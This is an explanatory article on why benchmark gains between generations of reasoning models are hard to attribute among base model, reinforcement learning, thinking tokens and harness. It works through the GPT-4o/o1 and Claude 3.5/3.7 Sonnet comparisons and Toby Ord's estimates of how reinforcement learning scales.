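# Why gains between generations of reasoning models are hard to attribute

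## What changes between two reasoning models, and what outsiders can see

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Like every language model, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024 with o1, and new ones now come out within days of each other. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Developers announce each model with a table of test scores, in which it usually beats its predecessor.

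Such a table shows a gain but not its cause. Between two generations, the developer may have trained a new network from scratch, spent more on teaching the model to reason, let it write more before answering, or improved the software it runs in. Usually several of these changed together, and developers publish little about the first two. Attribution means working out which change produced the gain, and it is hard because of how these models are built.

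### From raw text to a working system

Developers first train a network to predict the next token of a very large body of text. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces the base model, which has not yet been trained to reason. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pre-training most of the credit. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning as ways to draw out abilities that the base model already has. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), gives reinforcement learning somewhat more credit because it has a record of finding solutions that go beyond the training data, though he thinks this takes a great deal of compute in language models.

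Pachocki concedes that the line between the phases can blur. Mid-training is an example. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) is one of several papers that note the term has no standard definition. It defines mid-training as an intermediate phase, shorter than pre-training and typically longer than fine-tuning, that mixes general text with more specialised data such as code, mathematics and instructions. *OctoThinker* (2025) includes preparing the model for later training among the purposes of mid-training. Mid-training is grouped here with the base model because it comes before reasoning training, but that is a choice of classification. If a developer adds a large stock of worked mathematics at this stage and reinforcement learning then goes better, one analyst could attribute the gain to the base model and another to reasoning training.

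Reasoning training consists mostly of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Some developers also use supervised training on worked solutions. Sometimes another model writes these solutions, a shortcut called distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) rejects distillation on principle in its report on MAI-Thinking-1, and describes reinforcement learning over many thousands of steps, with curves showing test performance during training. Such curves are rarely available for leading models, and Ord notes that companies often treat them as confidential.

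Once the model is in use, it writes thinking tokens before answering a question. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, puts their number at from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A setting called reasoning effort changes how much the same model thinks.

Around the model runs a harness, also called a scaffold: the software that gives it tools, carries its memory between steps and manages its context, which is the text the model has in front of it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide this work into six functions:

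- turning raw feedback from the environment into something the model can use
- selecting what goes into the context
- coordinating retries, delegation and stopping
- carrying out the actions that the model proposes
- saving memory and files
- enforcing permissions and budgets

A model that proposes to edit a file has edited nothing until the harness does it.

### What a benchmark score belongs to

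A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the model has to fix reported bugs in real software projects. Launch tables print the score beside the model's name, but the score depends on the network, its training, how long it spends thinking, and the harness it runs in.

The harness alone can change a model's benchmark score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models (GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest harness had no retries or checks. The most elaborate compressed the context, checked each step and could roll back to an earlier state. Switching from the simplest to the most elaborate raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5% and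 the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were at most 5 points apart, and each model came first in one harness.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models that were already close together on a leaderboard, so the differences between them were small by design. With 100 tasks and two runs of each, a two-point gap amounts to about two tasks. Some of the changes in ranking may therefore be due to chance, though the gains of 8.5 to 13 points are harder to explain that way.

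How far this carries over depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different harnesses rank the same models on the same tasks. The agreement coefficient was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing published research, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests web browsing, although the uncertainty range for the 0.15 figure runs from almost zero to 0.58.

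A harness can also hide a difference between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) orders harnesses by how much of the work they leave to the model. When the software performs every critical step and the model only fills in slots, average scores are highest and the models tie. A new generation tested in such a harness will look like less of an advance than it is.

### Four factors, sixteen combinations

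The score is then a function of four things:

score = f(B, R, T, H)

B stands for the base model, R for the reasoning training, T for the thinking tokens and H for the harness. If each has an old level, 0, and a new level, 1, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. A launch table usually shows results for two of them, f(B₀, R₀, T₀, H₀) and f(B₁, R₁, T₁, H₁).

Attribution means saying how much of the gain would have occurred had only one factor changed. It is a counterfactual, a claim about a system that in most cases nobody outside the developer has ever run. For the base model it is

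f(B₁, R₀, T₀, H₀) − f(B₀, R₀, T₀, H₀),

which is the score of the new base model after the old reasoning training, with the old amount of thinking and in the old harness, less the score of the old system.

One obstacle to attributing a gain is a confound, which is something that changed along with the factor of interest and could explain the same gain. Suppose a gardener plants a new variety of tomato in the same spring that she puts up a greenhouse, and her crop doubles. The gain could come from the new variety or the greenhouse. She can separate the two effects by planting some of the new variety outdoors and some of the old variety in the greenhouse.

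But she might then find that the new variety does no better than the old one outdoors, that the old one hardly benefits from the glass, and that only the two together double the crop. This is an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The new variety caused none of the doubling if she compares the plants outdoors, and nearly all of it if she compares the plants under glass, and both answers are correct. A better experiment would remove a confound, but an interaction remains even with complete data.

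With four factors, the base model alone can change under eight different combinations of settings for the other three. If the factors interact, the effect of that change may differ between combinations, so anyone who attributes a gain to one factor has to state which combination they assume. There is good reason to expect these factors to interact. Ord argues that reinforcement learning enabled models to use much longer thinking, in which case the value of T depends on R. In the three-by-three experiment, GLM-5.1 gained about 50% more from the fullest harness than the other two models did.

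### Who can change what

Anyone with access to an old model and its successor can, in principle, run both with less or more thinking, in the old harness or the new one. Those runs cover eight of the sixteen combinations of base model, reasoning training, thinking and harness. The other eight pair the old base model with the new reasoning training, or the reverse, and only the developer can build those. Outsiders can therefore estimate what thinking and the harness contribute, but they can only estimate the contributions of the base model and the reasoning training together, not separate them. This limit is looser for open-weight models, whose developers publish the network itself, if the base model is published too.

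| Factor | Who can change it after release | Usually public | Usually not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (B) | Developer only | Knowledge cutoff, size of the context window | Parameters, architecture, training data and compute |
| Reasoning training (R) | Developer only | That reinforcement learning took place | RL compute, RL data, training curves |
| Thinking tokens (T) | Users, within limits | Effort settings, billed token counts | The raw chain of thought |
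| Harness (H) | Users, except for the parts on the developer's servers | Tools and features on offer | Often, the full harness behind a published score |

Even the eight open combinations are hard to fill, because an effort setting is a word such as "low" or "high", not a fixed number of tokens. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any setting. Defaults also differ between models, with GPT-5.5 set to medium and Claude Fable 5.2 to high. A user can cap the length of the output, but this is a poor substitute for having the model think briefly, because a model that reaches the cap stops, sometimes before it has written any answer.

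Users also can't always turn thinking off to see how a model performs without it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that this isn't possible for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and TecAdmin reports that Fable 5.2 always thinks.

Training also affects T. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model to complete tasks in fewer tokens. A new generation may therefore think for more or less time than the old one at the same effort setting, so comparing both "at high effort" does not hold thinking fixed. A matched-token comparison avoids relying on effort settings by comparing two models at the same number of output tokens.

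Users have more control over the harness. They can choose the tools, keep or drop earlier reasoning between calls, shorten a long history and let the model delegate to subagents. But the developer still controls parts of it. Programmers can pass a model's earlier reasoning back to it only in a form they cannot read, and GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through Responses, the newer of OpenAI's two main programming interfaces. Anyone whose harness called tools through the older interface has to change the harness to test the model.

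### What is on the public record

For closed models, much more is public about T and H than about B and R. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the price ($10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens), a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, five effort levels and the available tools. It does not give the training compute or the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. OpenAI also does not offer fine-tuning of this model, so customers cannot make even a small change to the trained network. Disclosure for GPT-5.5 was much the same. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's architecture, parameter count, training data and methods as undisclosed.

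Some of the public details are weak clues to the hidden ones. A later knowledge cutoff suggests a new base model, but a developer could also add recent text to an old one through mid-training. A higher price may mean a larger network or a larger profit margin. Users of OpenAI's models get an exact count of the reasoning tokens and at most a summary of their content.

In November 2026 OpenAI broke with this habit in one respect, when Pachocki's essay gave the log-perplexity of the company's base models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the next token on average, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13 models in the series since GPT-3.5. The log-perplexity is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models.

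Chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the measure, however much it improves what the model can do. Pachocki lists this as a weakness, but it helps with attribution because a change in the measure points to the base model rather than to reasoning. The measure cannot show how many benchmark points that change accounts for.

Outsiders also cannot check the figures, because the test text is OpenAI's internal code and GPT-6 Astra does not return the token probabilities they would need to compute perplexity themselves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no such measurements are available from other laboratories.

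### Why the split matters

A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for its thinking every time the model is used. OpenAI's guide includes a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of which are thinking tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's price, a reply of that size costs about six cents, and roughly five cents of that is for text the customer never sees.

Ord estimates that reinforcement learning raised the total training cost of the first reasoning models to about 1.01 times that of the base model, while most of their headline results needed about 30 times as much computation per use. Two models with equal scores can therefore differ greatly in how much they cost to run.

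Forecasts also depend on how much each factor contributed to past gains. Reasoning training was cheap to expand while it was a small part of total training spending. Once a developer spends as much on it as on pre-training, a further tenfold increase multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5 (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10). Ord judged in October 2025 that the leading companies were at that point or close to it. If reinforcement learning produced the recent gains, the next ones should therefore cost more. If longer thinking produced them, the limit is what customers will pay per answer. If the base models produced them, the trend to watch is OpenAI's log-perplexity, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

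## The first reasoning models compared with their presumed base models

Gains should be easiest to attribute at the start of the series, where the older model had no reasoning training. If the developer built its first reasoning model on the older model's base, B stays the same and only R and T change. The harness also hardly matters when the test is a list of exam questions answered in text. Analysts found two pairs that seemed to fit: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But neither company stated in its launch documents that its two models share a base, so the shared base is an assumption in both comparisons.

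### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September 2024, along with o1-preview, an early version available immediately. The full model came out on 5 December, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI compared the new scores with those of GPT-4o, its existing chat model. Two of the tests come up throughout this section. AIME is an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, and GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level.

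| Correct answers (%) | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, majority of 64 answers | o1-preview, one answer | o1, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 13.4 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 77.3 |

OpenAI attributes the improvement to a reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively, and it ran o1 at the highest thinking setting. Both the reinforcement learning and the amount of thinking therefore changed. OpenAI didn't name o1's base model in the announcement, so that may have changed too.

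The column for 64 answers gives some evidence about the effect of T. Asking GPT-4o the same question 64 times and taking the most common answer uses about 64 times as many tokens, without any reasoning training. That is roughly the combination f(B₀, R₀, T₁, H₀), which launch tables usually leave out. Voting raised GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points on GPQA Diamond, where the gap to o1 was 26.7 points, and by 4.1 points on AIME, where the gap was 65.1. Voting is a poor substitute for long thinking, though, because the 64 attempts can't build on one another and a vote doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

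The Decoder reported that researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, made GPT-4o produce very large numbers of tokens on GPQA, either by voting or by revising its own answers. Accuracy rose only slightly. The researchers extrapolated that GPT-4o would still score more than 10 points below o1-preview with $1,000 of output tokens. They thought reinforcement learning and better search methods were the likely reasons, but did not rule out better training data. Extra tokens alone therefore don't explain o1's higher accuracy, but the experiment cannot show whether it came from a better base model or better reasoning training.

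### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI put a size on the whole change. They asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The answer is a factor called the compute-equivalent gain, and the method has four steps:

1. Collect the training compute and the benchmark scores of several models from one family, such as the GPT series.
2. Fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve, flat near the bottom and the top) that gives the score for any amount of pre-training compute.
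3. Take the reasoning model's score and read off the curve how much compute would produce it.
4. Divide that by the training compute of the non-reasoning model.

If S is the fitted curve, s₁ the score of the reasoning model and C₀ the training compute of the non-reasoning model, then

compute-equivalent gain = S⁻¹(s₁) / C₀.

Ho and Berg estimate that OpenAI would have had to train GPT-4o with about nine times the compute to match o1's score on GPQA Diamond, but they think the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. They repeated the calculation for o1-preview and o3, and for two mathematics tests: MATH level 5, which has high-school competition problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. Their estimates for the OpenAI and Claude models ranged from 1x, meaning no gain from reasoning, to 100x, with a central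 value of about 10x.

Some of this width comes from uncertainty about training compute, which is on the horizontal axis. A separate Epoch AI table of model scores lists GPT-4o's training compute as "not known" and gives no figure for any Claude model. It does give an estimate for GPT-4, but the 90% range runs from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a factor of more than five. Any error in C₀ carries over to the estimated gain. If GPT-4o took half the compute that Ho and Berg assumed, and the curve stayed the same, the true gain would be twice their figure.

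The sigmoid's shape also makes the compute-equivalent gain very sensitive to small errors in high scores, and reasoning models score high on MATH level 5. If the sigmoid is a logistic curve from 0% to 100%, and going from 50% to 55% takes twice the compute, then going from 90% to 95% takes about 13 times the compute. Ho and Berg add that when the gain is very large, the matching pre-training run may be impossible because there isn't enough text to train on.

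They also note that the method underestimates the gain from reasoning. Later models in a family usually had better training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve is steeper than compute alone would make it. As a result, the estimate of how much compute would match the reasoning model's performance without reasoning is too low.

Ho and Berg's chart of the raw scores compares o1-preview with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was released two months after o1-preview. OpenAI can't have built o1-preview from that version, although the two may share a base model. The pairing for o3 is even more doubtful, and Ho and Berg say that OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1.

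None of these comparisons separates the effect of o1's reasoning training from the effect of its long thinking. The 9x figure includes both, and nobody outside OpenAI could run o1 with the thinking switched off.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did have such a switch. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2025) announced the model on 24 February 2025 as a hybrid that could answer normally or use "extended thinking", with a limit on thinking tokens that programmers could set. A companion post, *Claude’s extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025), explains that the switch gives "the very same model" more time instead of calling up a different one. Comparing 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off therefore holds B and R fixed, which no comparison with o1 could do.

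The base model in this pair is less certain. It is presumed to be the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, often called "3.6" to tell it apart from the June model of the same name. Ho and Berg assumed that 3.7 Sonnet was this model with some reasoning training added. Their evidence was one phrase in the launch post, which calls 3.7 Sonnet in standard mode "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". The upgrade could have consisted of reasoning training alone or included much more.

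On that assumption, Epoch AI could split the gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet into a part from training and a part from thinking. It first computed the gain with 3.7 Sonnet's thinking turned off, then computed it again with three different amounts of thinking allowed. Dividing each gain with thinking by the gain without it gives the factor due to thinking. Epoch AI found that training and thinking contributed roughly equally. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2x from training and 3.2x from thinking, not 5x from each.

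Even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet writes out some working before its answer, and more of it than 3.5 Sonnet does. Ho and Berg report that it produces two to three times as many output tokens in this mode, and that extended thinking multiplies the number by another 10 to 20. They mention the longer output with thinking off as a source of uncertainty but don't adjust the split for it, so their method counts any benefit from those extra tokens as a benefit of training.

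### Ord's split at matched tokens

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (3 October 2025) used the same Epoch data to plot each model's score against the average number of tokens it produced, with the tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points for 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off and on, lie close to a straight line. The point for 3.5 Sonnet lies a little below that line.

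Let L be the line for 3.7 Sonnet, s₀ the score of 3.5 Sonnet, n₀ the number of tokens 3.5 Sonnet writes, and n₁ the number 3.7 Sonnet writes when it thinks longest. Then

training boost = L(n₀) − s₀

thinking boost = L(n₁) − L(n₀).

The training boost is how much better 3.7 Sonnet would do than 3.5 Sonnet if both wrote the same amount. The thinking boost is what 3.7 Sonnet gains by writing more.

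| Test | Training boost (points) | Thinking boost (points) | Share from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains of thought are about 30 times as long as 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for both models, including thinking tokens, so the output cost about 30 times as much.

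The same data can give an even split or a lopsided one mostly because the analyses draw the line between training and thinking in different places. On Ord's trend for MATH level 5, a 30-fold increase in tokens brings 28 points, so a doubling brings about 6 points and a tripling about 9. 3.7 Sonnet therefore gains about 6 to 9 points from its longer answers with thinking off. Counting those points as training instead of thinking, as Ho and Berg in effect do, attributes 12 to 15 of the 34 points to training, or 35% to 44%. The rest of the disagreement comes from averaging over different tests and from measuring in compute instead of percentage points.

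Ord's way of dividing the gain is better for measuring what the extra tokens achieved, because it counts all of them. But the training boost depends on L(n₀), the score 3.7 Sonnet would get if it wrote as little as 3.5 Sonnet, and nobody measured that. Even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet writes at least twice as much, so Ord has to extend the line beyond its lowest data point. He also has to assume that a token of ordinary working helps as much as a token of extended thinking. That may not hold, because *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that a model writing more than usual can be a sign that it is struggling.

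### Straight lines and bounded scores

A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight trend can't continue forever. Ord had pointed out in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025) that a line that looks straight on a logarithmic axis is often the middle of an S-curve. The resulting error in his split depends on which end of the S-curve the data are near.

Near the maximum score, the true curve flattens to the right and falls faster to the left than a straight line through the same points. Extending the line to the left therefore overestimates 3.7 Sonnet's score with few tokens, and so overestimates the boost from training. If MATH level 5 scores are high enough for this to matter, thinking accounts for more than 82% of the gain.

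Near the floor, the error is in the opposite direction. An S-curve flattens out at the bottom while a straight line keeps falling towards zero, so the line underestimates 3.7 Sonnet's short-answer score and therefore the training boost. Ord concedes that the straight line accounts for part of the extreme ratio on Mock AIME, but reports that the training boost remained substantially smaller than the thinking boost with every sigmoid he fitted.

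Percentage points are a questionable unit when scores are close to zero. Suppose 3.5 Sonnet had scored 5% on Mock AIME. Ord's first boost would raise the score to 9%, and the boost from thinking would then raise it to 54%. Thinking would account for 92% of the total gain in percentage points, but about 80% in log-odds, the scale on which a logistic curve becomes a straight line. Thinking contributes more on either scale, but its exact share depends on the scale used, and the 92% figure can't be assumed to hold for another test or model.

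### If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better base

There is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ in more than their reasoning training. Anthropic's model comparison table lists a training data cut-off of April 2024 for 3.5 Sonnet and October 2024 for 3.7 Sonnet. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* mentions web data up to November 2024 and new preference training to reduce needless refusals. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems doesn't add half a year of web text, so the base model must have changed too. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a commentary on the release, also described it as an upgrade to the underlying model combined with a move to reasoning.

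A better base model would inflate the share of the gain attributed to training in both analyses. Ord's training boost is the whole vertical gap between the old model and the new one at equal length, whatever caused it. If 3 of the 9 points on GPQA Diamond came from newer or better data, reasoning training would account for only 6, and thinking would account for 15 of the remaining 21, or 71% instead of 63%. In Ho and Berg's analysis, if the total gain is 10x and a better base contributes a factor of 2, reasoning accounts for only 5x. The thinking factor of 3.2x comes from a single network and doesn't change, so the even split becomes roughly 30% training and 70% thinking.

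Ord noticed this and wrote that a better base "would only help my main conclusion". He is right about the sizes of the two boosts, but a better base could also make the line for 3.7 Sonnet steeper, if a model that knows more gains more from each additional thousand tokens. Part of the thinking boost would then depend on B, and we can't tell how much from his data.

The choice of tests may have the opposite effect. Anthropic said it had optimised 3.7 Sonnet "somewhat less" for competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and more for its customers' work. Two of the three tests in the table are competition mathematics. A small training boost on those two tests doesn't show that the boost was small in everyday programming, and it is weak evidence about the boost at OpenAI, whose announcement of o1 featured competition mathematics prominently.

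### Whether longer thinking can be credited on its own

Ord attributes most of the gain to thinking, yet GPT-4o improved very little when it thought more. Both findings can hold if R and T interact, so that long thinking helps much only after reasoning training.

In competition mathematics, the share of the gain attributed to extra tokens can depend heavily on the order of the changes. If GPT-4o gets more tokens, by answering 64 times, before the rest of the change to o1, the tokens account for 4.1 of the 65.1 points gained, or 6%. If Claude gets its new training before the longer thinking, the thinking accounts for 45 of 49 points, or 92%. This isn't a proper two-by-two experiment, because the models, the exams and the ways of using tokens all differ, but correcting for those differences would have to change the results a lot to close the gap between 6% and 92%.

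Anthropic's data on the Claude pair show a similar pattern. On OSWorld, a test in which the model operates a computer with virtual mouse clicks and key presses, Anthropic plotted the scores of 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet against the number of steps each could take. The two models start with similar scores and both improve with more steps, but 3.7 Sonnet improves faster. How much a model gains from more computation at the time of use therefore depends on what Anthropic changed in the model.

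"82% from thinking" means that a customer who held 3.7 Sonnet to the answer length of 3.5 Sonnet would lose 28 of the 34 points gained on MATH level 5. It does not mean that Anthropic could have gained those 28 points without reasoning training, and Ord doesn't claim this. He separates the two boosts because of what the long chains cost to run, and his order, training first and thinking second, is right for that purpose. But most of his thinking boost should also be attributed to training if the question is what would have happened without reasoning training.

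Some later critics accept the split but dispute its implications. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought, but argues that the added inference cost doesn't last. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between 3.7 Sonnet and the next Sonnet. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. A split measured on one model in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how many reasoning tokens its successors will need.

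Another objection concerns what should count as a gain from thinking. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts a gain as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises relative to what a human would cost for the same task, which excludes a model that spends more because it has taken on a larger task. On Ord's three exams, both models answer the same questions, so the human cost is fixed and using 30 times the tokens does raise the relative cost. The objection is stronger for long programming tasks, where newer models write more partly because they get further.

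### What remains if the presumed bases are wrong

If o1 was built on a base model other than GPT-4o, most of the attribution would no longer hold. The 9x figure would then combine the effects of the base, the reasoning training and the thinking. The estimate of less than 20% extra training compute would also be unsupported, because it assumes that OpenAI didn't train a new base. It would still be true that using more tokens for voting and revision did not bring GPT-4o up to o1's performance, since that result doesn't depend on which base o1 used.

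Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses the same network with thinking on and off, so the difference between the two modes holds whatever model that network was developed from. Anthropic found that accuracy on mathematics questions rises with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, and that the model usually stops before it reaches its limit. Ord's estimates of the boost from training also still have some use as upper limits. If the upgrade to the base model didn't lower scores on these tests, reasoning training alone added at most about 6, 9 and 4 points at the old answer length, give or take the extrapolation error.

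Neither pair can show whether the ability to benefit from long thinking came from the reasoning training or from the better base. Outsiders could later get closer to an answer with DeepSeek's open-weight models, but Anthropic may already have had something close to one of the missing combinations. Its system card lists six snapshots of 3.7 Sonnet, starting with an early one that had "minimal finetuning". The company evaluated them before release, with thinking on and off where possible. Those evaluations tested for dangerous capabilities, and the card gives results only for the final model unless it notes otherwise.

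## o1, o3 and GPT-5: gains credited to more reinforcement learning

o1 already had reasoning training when OpenAI set out to improve on it. Its successors were o3, released in April 2025, and GPT-5, released that August. Comparing these models shows the effect of more reinforcement learning, provided that reinforcement learning is what changed.

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its researcher Nat McAleese wrote that "further scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1" powered the model (quoted in thezvi's *o3, Oh My*). At the launch, OpenAI (2025) said in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* that it had added an order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning", so the two increased together. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to search the web or run Python, which changes how much the model gains from a harness. The post doesn't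 name the base model.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi with an early version of o3 on Codeforces, a site that rates competitive programmers. o1-ioi was a version of o1 with extra reinforcement learning and a hand-designed procedure for producing and choosing between solutions. It reached a rating of 2214, better than 98% of contestants. The early o3 reached 2724, better than 99.8%, without the hand-designed procedure. It had learned on its own to check a solution by writing a second, slow and simple program and comparing the two outputs. The software around the model favoured the older system, so it can't explain the gain and may hide part of it. The paper credits "further RL training", but the ratings alone can't rule out a better base model or longer thinking.

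### Ord's exchange rate between training and thinking

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is the most ambitious public attempt to measure the returns to reinforcement learning compute. It appeared as an essay in October 2025 and then as a preprint, which the University of Oxford's repository lists as not peer reviewed. Ord starts from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both plot o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam, with one attempt per question, against compute on a logarithmic axis. The first chart shows compute used for reinforcement learning, and the second shows compute used for reasoning before answering. Each chart covers a range of about 100x.

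With 100 times as much thinking, accuracy rises from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rises from about 33% to about 66%. A factor of 100 is two tenfold steps, so the gain per tenfold step is

thinking: (80 − 20) / 2 = 30 points

reinforcement learning: (66 − 33) / 2 = 16.5 points.

Ord treats the slope for reinforcement learning (RL) as half the slope for thinking, so a model needs twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in thinking, or 100x, but four in RL, or 10,000x. By the same rule, 10x more RL compute gives about the same gain as 3x more thinking, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

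Ord then looks for the same slope elsewhere. In its o3 launch video, OpenAI showed accuracy on another version of AIME during training. The points for o1 cover three orders of magnitude of compute, and those for o3 cover one more. Over the full 10,000x range, the score rises from about 26% to 88%, close to what the rule predicts. He also uses OpenAI's charts of score against the amount of thinking, where o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5.

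The evidence for gains from more thinking is broader than the evidence for gains from more reinforcement learning. Ord finds that scores climb from 20% to 80% with 100x more thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. He notes that scores level off early or climb more slowly for other combinations of model and test. Both of his training curves for reinforcement learning come from one company and one mathematics exam.

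### How exact the 10,000x is

The horizontal axes of the o1 charts had no numbers when OpenAI published them. Ord worked out the range from the logarithmic scale, and a later version of the chart from OpenAI, with relative compute marked on it, confirms his reading. The absolute amounts are still missing. A commenter on *o1 A Technical Primer*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the two axes probably cover very different sums, because a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but not on every answer. Ratios can still be compared, but the charts can't show whether it is cheaper to add compute in training or in answering, because that depends on the starting amounts and on how many answers the developer will sell.

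Because the rule is a power of ten, small errors in reading the chart have large effects. The RL compute needed to go from 20% to 80% also depends on whether the curve is a straight line or the middle of an S-curve:

| Training chart | Straight line | Logistic S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| o1: 33% to 66% over 100x | 4,300x | 11,000x |
| o3 launch: 26% to 88% over 10,000x | 7,400x | 4,500x |

All four results are within about a factor of two of 10,000x, so the rule describes OpenAI's charts fairly well. But small errors in the percentages could weaken that fit. If the true rise on the o1 chart was from 30% to 69%, the straight-line answer falls to 1,200x, and if it was from 36% to 63%, the answer rises to 28,000x.

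A more basic problem is that the training curves may not hold the amount of thinking fixed. Models often write more as reinforcement learning goes on. During the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open-weight reasoning model, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, although DeepSeek had not tried to change the length. If o1's answers also got longer, part of the rise from 33% to 66% came from longer thinking. Reinforcement learning at a fixed length would then help less than the chart suggests, and the 10,000x figure would be too low.

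Longer answers could also explain why the slope is so shallow. Ord had linked the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt, since a long answer may earn a single mark of right or wrong. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a constant inefficiency would move the whole curve to the right without changing its slope. Ord agreed and suggested a mechanism that would. If answers get longer in proportion to the number of training steps, n, each step takes more compute than the last, and total compute grows as n². With 100x the compute, the developer gets only 10x the steps, so a score that rises with the logarithm of n rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute.

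Ord warned that this rests on fairly large assumptions. But if it is right, the half slope results from how OpenAI trained the model and is not a fixed property of reinforcement learning. The commenter suggested that developers could improve the returns by controlling answer length.

The presenters of the o3 launch chart did not explain what "compute" meant. Epoch AI concluded in an earlier analysis that it most likely means compute for reasoning training. The first point on the curve shows a score of around 25% on AIME with one ten-thousandth of the final compute, which would be very unlikely if the axis also included pre-training. o3's tenfold increase in RL compute is therefore reasonably well supported, although it is unknown how OpenAI counts that compute.

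### Three times the tokens

The comparison of o1 with o3 comes closest to a test of the rule in Ord's argument, because the prediction could have failed. OpenAI said that o3 had ten times the training compute of o1. The rule predicts that o1 will need 3.2 times as much thinking to match o3, and the chart shows about three times as much.

But the launch post's charts comparing o1 and o3 are headed "Cost vs performance", while Ord describes the gap as a difference in tokens. The two gaps are the same size only if both models cost the same per token. If o3 cost a third less per token, a threefold gap in cost would be a twofold gap in tokens. Ten times the RL compute would then help as much as twice the thinking, and matching 100x more thinking would take about 4 million times the RL compute instead of 10,000 times.

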